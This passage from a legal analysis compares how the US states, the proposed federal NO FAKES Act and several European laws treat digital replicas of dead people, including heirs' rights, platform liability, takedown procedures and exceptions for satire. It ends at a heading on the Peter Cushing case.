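The company lost in May 2007 because Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died. Within months, California's legislature changed the law so that the right is deemed to have existed at death, even for people who died before 1985, and passes with the remainder of an estate.

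The company now had to show that Monroe had been a Californian. But her estate had told courts and tax officials for four decades that she was a New Yorker, and in 1992 Anna Strasberg had relied on that claim to defeat a woman who said she was Monroe's daughter. The appeals court held that the company could not reverse a position that had already won it cases. New York did not recognize a right of publicity after death at the time, so the company had no right to enforce. The state's 2021 statute doesn't help the company because Monroe died before it took effect.

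### One dead actor in three productions

Suppose a film star domiciled in either Los Angeles or Manhattan dies in 2023, and her heirs register their claim. In 2027, three companies make replicas of her without asking her heirs.

If a studio casts a replica of a dead performer as a detective in a new thriller without permission, the heirs have a claim in either state, though in New York they must show that the studio knew it lacked permission. For a major star, the actual loss would probably be the licence fee, which could far exceed the minimum damages of $10,000 in California and $2,000 in New York. The minimums matter more when the replica appears in a cheap online video.

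The result changes if the replica plays the star herself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes New York's law as allowing such replicas without consent in documentaries and docudramas, but not in new fictional roles. California's law is broadly similar, but its exception would not protect a fabricated interview that film-makers deliberately passed off as real. New York's exception has no such condition, so the heirs might have a weaker claim there.

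A drinks company that used the replica in a commercial without consent would have broken the law even before the recent changes. Neither state requires proof that the company knew it lacked permission. California's minimum damages for this use are still only $750, but the heirs can also claim the company's profits from the commercial.

If a comedian uses a replica of a dead star in a sketch that mocks the star's acting, heirs who sue would probably lose, because both states exempt parody. Something like the Carlin special is a harder case, since its makers could call it satire while the family could argue that it supplied more of what Carlin used to sell. The two states may also differ on parodies used in advertising. New York's exemption expressly excludes works that amount to advertising a product. California's exceptions for replicas apply "for purposes of this section", which might let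 an advertiser argue that a parody needs no consent even in a commercial.

### Other states and people who were never famous

In 2020 Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *New York State Establishes Descendible Right Of Publicity* counted 23 other states with statutory publicity rights that pass to heirs. According to MultiState, these rights last from 10 to 100 years, depending on the state. Virginia's last 20. The length of time an actor's heirs keep control could therefore vary by several decades depending on the actor's last permanent home.

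Washington applies its law to everyone, wherever they lived. In 2014, a federal appeals court let the state protect the identity of Jimi Hendrix, who had been domiciled in New York, but limited its ruling to the facts of that dispute. IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* predicts further challenges from defendants with little connection to the state.

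The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026), which took effect in June, amended state law to add the "forged digital likeness", a digital image or voice recording that is indistinguishable from a genuine one, misrepresents the person, and is likely to deceive a reasonable viewer or listener. Unlike the rules in California and New York, this one might not cover a clearly labelled replica, although a labelled image could still count as an ordinary "likeness".

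Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment covers films and news. IP & Media Law Updates says it does, but Kalinowski, Bayard and Vallens (2026), in *Washington Becomes the Latest State to Expand Right of Publicity Protections*, expect courts to apply the existing exemptions for such works. Their reading seems better, because the law still applies only to goods, advertising and fundraising. Its coverage of non-profit fundraising may explain some of the disagreement.

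Washington also protects people whose identity had no commercial value, giving their heirs ten years of protection, compared with 75 for people whose identity was commercially valuable. Anyone who unlawfully uses a forged likeness faces a $3,000 civil penalty and must pay for non-economic harm even if they made no profit. If courts count the family's distress as non-economic harm, relatives could recover damages like those Tom Waits was awarded for hurt feelings.

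Most families of private people have no comparable claim in California or New York. Suppose a stranger clones a dead teacher's voice from her voicemail greeting and posts a video in which the cloned voice insults her pupils. Her identity had no commercial value, so her children could not use either state's statute, no matter how realistic the clone was. Washington's law wouldn't help unless the stranger was advertising, selling or raising money. Tennessee's publication clause might help, at least for the first twelve years after her death.

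## The NO FAKES bill and platform liability in the United States

Heirs with a valid claim under state law can sue the person who made a replica but may be unable to sue the website that shows it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most claims over what their users post, and courts disagree about whether it blocks claims based on state publicity rights. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give heirs a federal claim that Section 230 does not block. A committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz has since stopped it twice on the Senate floor.

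### Section 230 and publicity rights

Under Section 230, courts cannot treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In Reason's example, a user who posts something defamatory on Facebook is responsible for it, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. The immunity has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal copyright law clearly falls within the exception, but publicity rights are harder to place because they come from state law.

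In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), the court thought that internet services could not manage many different state laws.

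The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed with the Ninth Circuit in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, sued after her photograph appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The trial court followed the Ninth Circuit and dismissed her claim, but Judge Thomas Hardiman, writing for a divided court, reversed. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity*, the court reasoned that the exception does not mention federal law, although Congress specified state or federal law elsewhere in Section 230. The court added that Facebook had no evidence that differing state laws had caused the trouble the Ninth Circuit feared. *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023) notes that district courts in New Hampshire and New York had already taken the same view.

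An estate's chances may therefore depend on where it sues. If a video site hosts clips in a dead singer's cloned voice, Section 230 would block her heirs' publicity claim against the site in San Francisco but not in Philadelphia. The heirs could still lose there. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Third Circuit Holds that Newscaster’s Right of Publicity Claim can Proceed* pointed out that Facebook could escape liability under ordinary rules if the court saw it as merely distributing someone else's material.

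### Why generators may have no immunity

Section 230 protects platforms only for information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose software generates text, images or vocals may therefore be a provider itself. According to Lawfare, the social network X is an ordinary host when a user posts a fake image made elsewhere, but if X's own chatbot, Grok, produces an answer about whether the image is real, that answer may be X's own content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it does not protect the companies behind chatbots, according to Reason.

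Two decisions by the same California judge on 24 March 2026 show where the boundary of Section 230 immunity might lie. Both concerned fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's services. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains that in *Bouck v. Meta* the investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had produced some of the false text and images from the scammers' prompts. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because, on the facts alleged, Meta had helped create the advertisements. In *Suddeth v. Meta* the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements using their likenesses. Meta had immunity in that case because the scammers alone had chosen the content.

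*Bouck* is weak authority. The judge had to assume the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law barred it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling binds no other court. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that Section 230 can protect generative AI, drawing on decisions that treated algorithms as neutral channels for users' material. This argument seems weak for voice clones because the software supplies the voice, which is what the heirs object to, even though the user may supply the words.

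The point could matter in the Presley lawsuit against Suno in a California federal court. If Suno claimed immunity, the Ninth Circuit's ruling would prevent Presley's side from relying on the intellectual property exception for its Tennessee voice claim. Presley's side would have to argue, as the investors did in *Bouck*, that the company's own software made the material.

### Ten years after death, and up to seventy

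Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026 with seven other senators from each party. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, it is the fourth version in about three years. The Judiciary Committee then replaced the whole text and sent the new version to the full Senate on 24 June.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual, "living or dead", the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, whether or not they were famous and wherever they lived. This federal right would cover only computer-generated replicas, so it would not have helped Johnny Cash's trust against a human tribute singer.

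While alive, people could not sell their replica rights and could license them for at most ten years. A manager could therefore not buy an actor's replica rights outright, which California and New York allow. After the person's death, the heirs could sell the rights or license them for as long as they last. The bill has no equivalent of California's majority rule for co-owners, so it is unclear what would happen if a widow wanted to license a replica and her daughters did not.

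The right would last for ten years after death without registration. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death. Reaching that limit would take twelve renewals.

To renew the right each time, its holder would have to show authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in interstate or foreign commerce during the two years before it expired. Within the same two years, the holder would have to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, including a statement under penalty of perjury. The first filing would fall between the eighth and tenth years after death, and the last between the sixty-third and sixty-fifth. The right would end if the holder missed a filing. The Register would publish a directory of renewed rights, which film-makers could use to find whom to ask for permission. Registration during the first ten years would be voluntary,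 so the directory would be least complete for people who had died recently.

This design resembles the US Copyright Office's advice to Congress in its July 2024 report on digital replicas. The Office recommended a federal law that covered everyone during their lifetime. It was more cautious about the dead, recommending that any protection after death be limited in time, perhaps with an option to extend it while the person's identity remained in commercial use.

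The bill would also cover people who died before it became law, but only for later conduct. If the person had been dead for at least ten years, the rights holder would have to show public use during the two years before enactment and register within 90 days of the law taking effect. Since the law would take effect 180 days after enactment, estates would have about nine months from enactment to register. Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, could have federal protection against replicas until 2032, 70 years after her death, even though her estate lost its claim under state law. James Dean died in 1955, so he is already past the 70-year limit.

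### A family that wants no replica

For the first ten years after a death, the bill would help families who have little protection now. For example, the dead teacher's children could sue the stranger who cloned her voice, even though her voice had no commercial value and the stranger wasn't selling anything.

The renewal test would be much harder for the teacher's children to meet. Any authorised public use of the real voice or face would count, so heirs would not need to license a replica. As in Tennessee, a recording or film of the person that is still on sale would be enough. A singer's children could refuse every replica and still renew for decades, as long as her records stayed on sale. The teacher's children probably have only private recordings, so they would have to make her voice public themselves to keep strangers from using it.

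They might manage this at little expense, because the bill sets no minimum number of sales. A recording of her reading a story, on sale online for a dollar, could be enough. But some families want no replica because they want privacy, and others would not know they had to act in the eighth year. An actor's family that withdrew his films out of respect for his wishes could also lose the right.

A short term makes some sense if its purpose is to protect relatives in the worst years of mourning. It makes less sense for parents who lost a six-year-old and may live for another fifty years. The bill doesn't let families renew the right by declaring that they want no replicas, though Congress could add that option. It also doesn't let people permanently forbid replicas of themselves. They could at most leave the right to someone they trust to refuse permission.

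### Tools, distributors and hosts

The bill would make it unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public. This expressly includes businesses that supply recordings to music services. It would also be unlawful to offer certain tools, but only those that meet one of three conditions:

- their main design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people
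- they have only limited commercial use apart from that
- the company promotes them, or knowingly works with someone who promotes them, for that purpose

An app with a menu of 200 dead singers would probably meet the first condition. A general music generator such as Suno would not, unless its maker advertised it as a way to make new Elvis songs. The bill would also protect the makers of general tools from liability for replicas that other people make and publish with those tools. It is less clear whether this would protect a maker that publishes its users' songs on its own site.

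Most people and companies would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A song distributor that did not realise it was delivering a cloned voice would not be liable. If it later found out, it could still avoid liability by removing the song as soon as feasible.

Under the NO FAKES bill, online services that host users' uploads would become liable once they received a formal notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. The federal claim would count as intellectual property law under Section 230, so Section 230 would not protect hosts from it, even in California, but hosts that followed the bill's takedown rules would get a new safe harbour. The bill does not resolve the appeals courts' disagreement about how Section 230 applies to claims under state law.

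Streaming services would probably fall outside these takedown rules if they get their music from labels and distributors rather than directly from users. A notice from the estate could still give them knowledge of the replica. They would then need to remove it to avoid liability, but would have no duty to look for copies.

### How a takedown would work

The rights holder would send the host a signed notice that identifies the dead person and the location of the replica. The notice would have to include a good-faith statement that the use is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exemptions applies. A record company with an exclusive contract for a singer's recordings could also send one. Someone acting for the rights holder would have to swear that they have authority, but a person claiming to be the rights holder would not have to prove that claim, so a host would find it hard to tell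 a real heir from an impostor or a relative who does not hold the rights.

The host would have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but the bill sets no deadline in hours or days. Sites that mainly show users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match a digital fingerprint of the original. Copies already online when the host processed the notice would each need a separate notice.

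The fingerprint must make it effectively certain that different material does not match. The host could choose a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file, such as trimming a second from the end, produces a different code. Some hosts may use better matching, but it would still miss a new song in the same voice. The bill imposes no other duty to monitor uploads.

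Blackburn and Coons added an option to the 2026 version for an uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake to send a counter-notice. It would need a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a sworn explanation, contact details and an agreement to defend a lawsuit in federal court. Unless someone sued, the host could restore the material after at least 14 days, but would not have to.

The process is much easier for the complainant, who needs only an electronic signature. A comedian who works under a pseudonym might give up rather than reveal their name to an angry estate. The complainant could also obtain a subpoena requiring the host to identify the uploader. A court clerk would have to issue it if the papers were in order, without a judge first deciding whether the clip was lawful. The subpoena would help a family find someone tormenting them, but it could also help an estate intimidate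 a critic.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents in a notice that a clip is an unauthorised replica, or that no exemption applies, would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider these questions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. This should discourage careless mass complaints by companies, but it might also deter bereaved relatives who have no lawyer.

### What a violation would cost

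An individual would owe at least $5,000 for each work that contains an unauthorised replica. A business that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000 per work. The rights holder could instead claim actual losses plus the violator's profits if that total were higher, and could seek punitive damages for wilful violations.

A host that followed the safe harbour's rules would owe nothing. A host that made a good-faith effort to comply but failed, for example by overlooking a valid notice, would owe at least $25,000 per work. A host that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every unauthorised display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach that cap at 150 violations, so a single clip could reach it with 150 viewings if each viewing counts as a transmission.

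Oddly, if a clip had fewer than five displays or copies, this calculation would make a host that ignored the rules owe less than the $25,000 minimum for a host that tried to follow them. This would rarely matter if courts counted every viewing.

Winning plaintiffs would also recover their lawyers' fees. For a private family this may matter more than the minimum damages, since a lawsuit could easily cost more than $5,000. Winning defendants would recover fees only if the lawsuit was brought in bad faith.

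### Satire and the First Amendment

The bill's exemptions largely match California's, including those for satire, parody and biographical works. But a biographical work would lose its exemption if it gave the false impression of being an authentic recording, even if its makers did not intend to mislead. None of the exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. As in California and New York, an "AI-generated" label would not be a defence.

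Cruz thinks these exemptions may be inadequate. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about AI-generated images and videos like those President Trump shares, and about satirical sites such as *The Onion*. A court would probably protect an obvious *Onion* parody of a dead president. But the exemption applies to uses "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" satire or parody, so a judge could decide that a crude or cruel joke does not qualify.

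It is also uncertain how far the First Amendment lets heirs control expressive works. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court upheld a claim by the company that owned the Three Stooges' publicity rights against an artist who sold T-shirts with drawings of the dead comedians. The court said the First Amendment protects works that add significant creative elements, but it found that these drawings were literal likenesses. A digital replica is also a literal likeness, but the film around it may be entirely new, so this test does not clearly favour heirs or filmmakers.

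Many disputes would never reach a judge because the host would decide them first. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues that hosts would remove lawful material before checking whether it was lawful. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, also objects to the bill over satire and over-removal. The incentives support this concern, since a host that wrongly left a clip online could owe $25,000 or more, while the bill gives an uploader no way to make the host restore a lawful one.

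The bill partly protects a platform's own judgment. A host that reasonably believed something was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. This limit does not cover a host that recognised a replica but reasonably believed it was parody, so Mullin's further objection, that the bill does not protect a platform's judgment, holds for satire. Extending the limit to hosts that reasonably believed an exemption applied would give them a reason to leave satire online.

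The bill's supporters think it already strikes the right balance. The RIAA, which represents American record companies, calls it "measured" and says it protects individual rights while limiting costly litigation. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, cites the counter-notice procedure and the exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The counter-notice procedure would help a documentary company with lawyers, but probably not an anonymous comedian.

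### Which state laws would survive

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as films and songs. But it would leave in place state laws "regarding a digital replica" that existed on 2 January 2025, and state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. State claims over advertisements would mostly continue because an ordinary advertisement is not an expressive work.

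Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in effect since July 2024, and California's replica rule, in effect since 1 January 2025, should both survive because they predate the bill's cut-off of 2 January 2025. If a Californian performer's heirs missed a federal renewal, they could still use the state's 70-year right. New York's stronger rule dates from December 2025 and would probably be lost for films and songs. The state's earlier rule existed on the cut-off date, but it is unclear whether heirs could rely on it again after New York had replaced it. Washington's 2026 amendment should largely survive because it concerns goods, advertising and fundraising.

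The Copyright Office had recommended that states remain free to offer stronger protection than federal law. The bill would keep the older state laws but stop states from improving their rules on films and songs. It would not create a single national rule either, because an estate in Tennessee could bring both federal and state claims over the same song.

### The bill in the Senate

The committee vote on 18 June was unanimous, but some senators had doubts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republican senators Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Cruz raised First Amendment concerns, while Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to platforms' obligations. Cruz asked whether the bill sufficiently protected parody made with AI, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

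Blackburn also tried to include the bill in a wider package. A spokesperson quoted by ArcaMax in June said she was negotiating with the White House over legislation that would combine it with child-safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Raw Story reports that the effort failed and that Cruz had told Trump the package could not realistically pass the Senate.

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected but offered to work with her on the bill. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and would target online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings and broad support. Neither reply addresses the risk that hosts will remove lawful satire to protect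 themselves.

Cruz blocked the bill again on 17 November. Senate leaders could still schedule a debate and an ordinary vote despite his objections, but as of early December 2026 the full Senate had not voted on it. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

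## Denmark's law on imitations and the rest of Europe

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host can lose its immunity once it knows it is storing illegal content. The DSA mostly leaves other laws to determine what is illegal, and in several European countries no law clearly forbids a replica of a dead person. Denmark's government wants to close this gap with a bill that would require consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of anyone, until 50 years after their death.

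### A bill that missed two start dates

Nine Danish parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025. A first draft, in the files of Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, set a start date of 31 March 2026. The government then notified the European Commission of a version that would have started on 1 July. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the Commission issued comments on 3 February.

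Both dates passed without a law. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, was introducing the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year. Olson (2026), in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, already called it a law on 7 December, more than three weeks before Stampe's hoped-for start date.

The culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version sent to the Commission, includes detailed notes on how courts should interpret it. The October bill may differ in places, but its exception for satire seems to be the same, judging by Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

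### One right for everyone and another for performers

Section 73a of the draft would protect the appearance, voice and movements of every natural person, famous or not. Section 65a would protect performers against imitations of their performances. If someone cloned a dead author's voice to read a novel aloud, section 65a would apply. If they used the same voice in a fake television interview, the heirs would have to rely on section 73a.

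Both rights would last for 50 years after the year of death. Protection for Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, would expire at the end of 2027, and protection for Johnny Cash, who died in 2003, at the end of 2053. This assumes that the law covers people who died before it takes effect. The draft doesn't exclude them, but its transitional rule is only about agreements.

Section 73a, the general right, would apply to people of any nationality. Section 65a, the right for performers, would cover only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Presley's heirs could therefore use section 73a in Denmark, but probably not section 65a.

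The ministry chose 50 years partly because relatives may find a replica offensive soon after a death. It thought a perpetual right would restrict expression too much, and that 50 years was enough to prevent serious damage to the historical record. Concern for relatives would justify a much shorter term in most cases. The historical argument is also weak, since a fake speech by a dead prime minister could mislead people just as easily after the protection expires.

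The draft is clearer about who may act for dead performers than about who may act for other dead people. Section 65a adopts the inheritance rules for copyright. Under these rules, Danish authors can leave instructions about their copyright in a will that bind even a spouse and children, so an actor could apparently forbid replicas for the full 50 years. Neither the NO FAKES bill nor California's statute gives performers such a direct way to bind their heirs.

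Section 73a has no equivalent rule. It requires the consent of "the person being imitated", which a dead person can't give. Read literally, it would ban every realistic replica of a dead person who had not agreed while alive. A court would more likely let the heirs decide, but then it would have to settle disagreements between them, such as when a son wants a museum to recreate his mother's voice and a daughter doesn't.

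### Confusion, labels and private use

An imitation would count as realistic only if people could confuse it with the real person. According to the notes, a face with discreet fangs or elven ears might still qualify, unlike one with neon green skin and pink eyes. A clear statement that the material is digitally generated would also usually take it outside section 73a.

This differs sharply from the rules in California and New York. A Danish widow distressed by a clone of her husband would probably have no claim if the maker labelled it clearly.

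The confusion test may also make it harder to protect famous people who have died. If a clip shows a singer who died in 1996 commenting on this year's election, a defendant could argue that nobody would take it for a real recording because the singer's death is well known. Heirs would have a stronger case against a fabricated interview dated 1990 or a fabricated "lost" song.

The draft covers only imitations that someone makes available to the public. A daughter could talk to a chatbot of her father at home, and a generator could produce a clone for one customer, without breaking these rules. The draft also covers only digital imitations, so a tribute singer like the one in the Cash case would not need the heirs' permission.

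A publisher who relied on consent would have to prove it. The person imitated would not have to show that the publisher meant harm. Breaking either section would not carry a fine, but a court could order the material removed from a platform. For an imitated performance, the performer could also claim a reasonable fee and compensation, including for distress. Claims under section 73a would follow the ordinary rules on compensation.

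Danish criminal law already covers some of the worst cases. It forbids publishing private images of a dead person without justification, and it generally covers defamation of the dead for 20 years. The new right would apply even if a clone said nothing insulting and revealed nothing private.

### Satire and the choice of copyright law

Section 73a would not apply to an imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. It would still apply if the imitation were misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The notes give the example of a fake police chief who urges people to take the law into their own hands. According to the notes, a joke should also be clear from both the picture and the sound, because people often watch videos on mute.

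Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that this limit on the exception could make it unclear when satire is lawful. Members of parliament took up the point in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* and noted that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". Stampe told B.T. that the line would be hard to draw and that this would fall to the courts.

A platform would usually decide first, judging whether a clip is mainly a joke, whether it misleads anyone and how much harm it could do. The question of harm is odd for a clip of a dead politician, because the draft is concerned with the interests of living people, such as health, property and private life. A false accusation in the politician's voice could damage the person it accuses, but it is less clear what would count as serious harm to the politician.

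Imitations of performers' work would come under the ordinary copyright exception for parody, caricature and pastiche. That exception does not mention criticism of power, and a court can refuse to apply it if the parody unreasonably harms the rights holder's legitimate interests. A comedian who imitated a dead actor's stage performance might therefore have a narrower defence than one who imitated the same actor having a conversation.

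Hugenholtz (2025), in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, accepted the aim but considered copyright the wrong legal framework. A parliamentary question about this objection, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), concerned an apparent paradox: copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, while this bill is meant to stop people sharing. The objection has some merit, because the draft lets performers' heirs trade in replicas under rules written for songs and books.

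The ministry's answer was partly practical. Copyright already covers much of the material that people use to make replicas, so it seemed sensible to keep the rules together. The ministry also recognised that one of the new rights was a personal right, and proposed renaming the statute the "Copyright etc. Act". By contrast, *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) describes section 73a as a form of intellectual property protection.

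Rosemarijn Dral, a member of the Dutch parliament, has also drafted a proposal for legislation on deepfakes. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares it with Denmark's.

### How a complaint works under the Digital Services Act

Suppose a stranger uploads a fake "lost" song in a dead Danish singer's voice to a video site. At first the DSA protects the site from liability, because the site doesn't know about the illegal content. The site also has no general duty to monitor uploads.

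The singer's daughter can then use the site's electronic complaint form. She has to give the song's exact location, her name and her email address, explain why the song is illegal, and state that she believes the complaint is accurate. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the Danish draft as an attempt to supply the legal basis for such complaints. Without that basis, she might be able to show that the song was fake but not that it was illegal.

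The daughter's complaint counts as giving the site knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". In that case, the site must remove or block the song promptly to keep its immunity, though the DSA sets no deadline in hours. The site must tell her what it decided and how she can challenge the decision.

The site must tell the uploader why it removed the song, and all but the smallest platforms must give the uploader at least six months to complain, free of charge. After that, either side can go to a certified dispute body, whose decision is not binding. This process is much easier for an anonymous comedian than the notarised counter-notice in the NO FAKES bill.

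A national regulator may give "trusted flagger" status to organisations that have expertise in illegal content, work carefully and are independent of the platforms. Platforms must give these organisations' notices priority, but they do not have to agree with them. A performers' organisation with this status could help the heirs of singers and actors, but the family of a dead teacher would be less likely to have an organisation to turn to.

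A platform that ignores complaints risks fines as well as a lawsuit. Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, pointed out that the Danish regulator and the European Commission can both impose them. Under the DSA, they can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The fines are for failures to run the system properly, so a single mistaken decision about a song would be unlikely to lead to a large one.

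The Danish draft would go further than the DSA for performers by applying an EU copyright rule. That rule makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they remove material after a complaint and make serious efforts to obtain a licence, block specific material that rights holders have identified and stop removed material from returning. The singer's daughter could therefore expect a platform to block further copies of the fake song. The dead teacher's children would have only the DSA's notice procedure, because section 73a does not include the copyright rule.

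Even a successful complaint may work only in Denmark. The Danish culture ministry warned that material a platform removed there could stay visible elsewhere. If the daughter persuaded the site to block the song in Denmark, her cousin in Malmö, Sweden, could still play it.

The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state that complies with EU law. A family in another country can use the same form as the Danish daughter, but the reasons they can give depend on their national law.

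### Ten years in Germany, and longer for dignity

German law has protected images of the dead since 1907. For ten years after a person's death, Section 22 of the statute on artistic copyright (KUG) requires relatives' consent to publish the person's picture. The spouse or registered partner and the children decide, or the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child.

In Germany, a general right of personality developed by judges covers voices. In 1989, an appeals court in Hamburg stopped radio advertising that imitated the dead comedian Heinz Erhardt. In 2025, a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to a living dubbing actor, Manfred Lehmann, after a YouTuber used an AI voice that sounded like his. Together, these decisions suggest that heirs could act against an AI voice clone in an advertisement.

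The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that heirs can also claim damages for unauthorised use of a dead person's name or picture. Marlene Dietrich had died in 1992, and the producer of a musical about her had licensed her name and picture for merchandise and a special edition of a car. Her daughter sued, and the court held that the commercial side of Dietrich's personality right had passed to the daughter as her heir.

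Seven years later, the same court limited how long this commercial protection lasts. The organisers of an exhibition about the actor Klaus Kinski had used the web address kinski-klaus.de without his heirs' consent. The court ruled against the heirs and adopted the ten-year term from section 22, partly because the public has an interest in being able to discuss the lives of famous people.

Protection of a dead person's dignity can last longer. In 1989 the court accepted that the painter Emil Nolde's reputation still deserved protection against forged works more than 30 years after his death. However, relatives who sue to protect that dignity can normally get an order to stop but no compensation.

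If a German singer died eight years ago, the heirs could object to any advertisement that used a clone of the singer's voice and claim a licence fee. In the twelfth year after the death, an advertiser could probably use the clone for free if the advertisement was tasteful. If the clone made racist remarks, the relatives might still have a claim. A host could assess the first complaint much more easily, because it could check the date of death and ask for proof of consent. For the later complaint, it would have to judge how badly the clip distorted the singer's life.

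### Alain Dorval's voice and French law

In France, the right to control one's image ends at death. Relatives can sue only for harm to themselves, which they can establish by showing an attack on the dead person's memory. In 2010 France's highest civil court upheld a claim by the family of Ilan Halimi, a young man whose kidnappers had tortured and murdered him. A magazine had published a photograph the kidnappers took of him in captivity, and the court found that this violated the family's own privacy.

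A replica that seems harmless is much harder to challenge on this basis. In January 2025 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs announced it had recreated the voice of Alain Dorval for the French version of *Armor*, a film with Sylvester Stallone. Dorval, who had dubbed Stallone into French for decades, died in February 2024. After a trailer drew criticism from the public and other dubbing actors, his daughter, the government minister Aurore Bergé, said the family had agreed only to a test, and that she and her mother were to have the final say before anyone used the voice.

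If Bergé's account is right, her best legal argument would have been that the company broke an agreement. Without that agreement, she would have had to show that hearing her father's voice in a Stallone film injured her personally. That would not have been easy, because the clone was used for the same work that had made him famous. Other dubbing actors could lose work to a dead colleague's clone, but French law on images of the dead does not protect that economic interest.

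French criminal law might help with some replicas. According to IP Helpdesk, it covers publishing AI-generated images or words of a person without their consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher states it. A publisher could therefore avoid the offence by labelling the replica. Like Denmark's section 73a, the rule is also hard to apply to the dead, because it depends on consent they can no longer give.

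A French family complaining to a host therefore has to explain both what the clip contains and how it has injured them. The injury might be obvious if a cloned voice mocks a child's death, but probably not if a new advertisement imitates a dead actor's usual manner. The host could then reasonably decide that it can't tell whether the advertisement is illegal.

### Relatives' consent in Spain and Italy

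Spain's Organic Law 1/1982, under which the Dalí Foundation lost its purely commercial claim, protects a dead person's dignity. If the will names nobody to enforce it, the spouse, descendants, parents or other ascendants, and siblings who were alive at the death can sue. Their right to sue has no fixed end date, but it ends when the last of them dies. If there are no such relatives, public prosecutors can act for up to 80 years after the death.

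A draft reform that Spain's government approved in January 2026 would treat the unauthorised use of someone's AI-generated image or voice as an unlawful intrusion. It would also let people use their wills to forbid the use of their image or voice after death. If an actor's will ruled out posthumous advertisements, a relative would no longer have to show that a particular advertisement was undignified.

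Italy's 1941 copyright law already requires consent to display or sell a person's portrait after death. The spouse and children decide or, if there are none, the parents and then more distant relatives. If they disagree, a court decides, and a written instruction from the dead person overrides them all. This handles family disputes better than Denmark's section 73a, which does not address them, although a family may not want to go to court over every request from a film-maker.

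The Italian rule has no stated end date. It has broad exceptions, including for images justified by the person's fame or public office and images that serve scientific, educational or cultural purposes. These exceptions do not apply if the image would harm the person's honour or reputation. The statute refers to portraits, so it suits a replica of a face better than a cloned voice.

Italy's Law 132/2025 made it a crime to publish deceptive AI-generated images, video or voices without a person's consent and thereby cause that person unjust harm. The offence is punishable by one to five years in prison. It seems to require a living victim, since the person harmed is also the one whose consent matters. Relatives could argue that a clone of their dead father harmed them, but a criminal court would have to read the statute more broadly than it is worded to agree.

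### The Peter Cushing case in Britain

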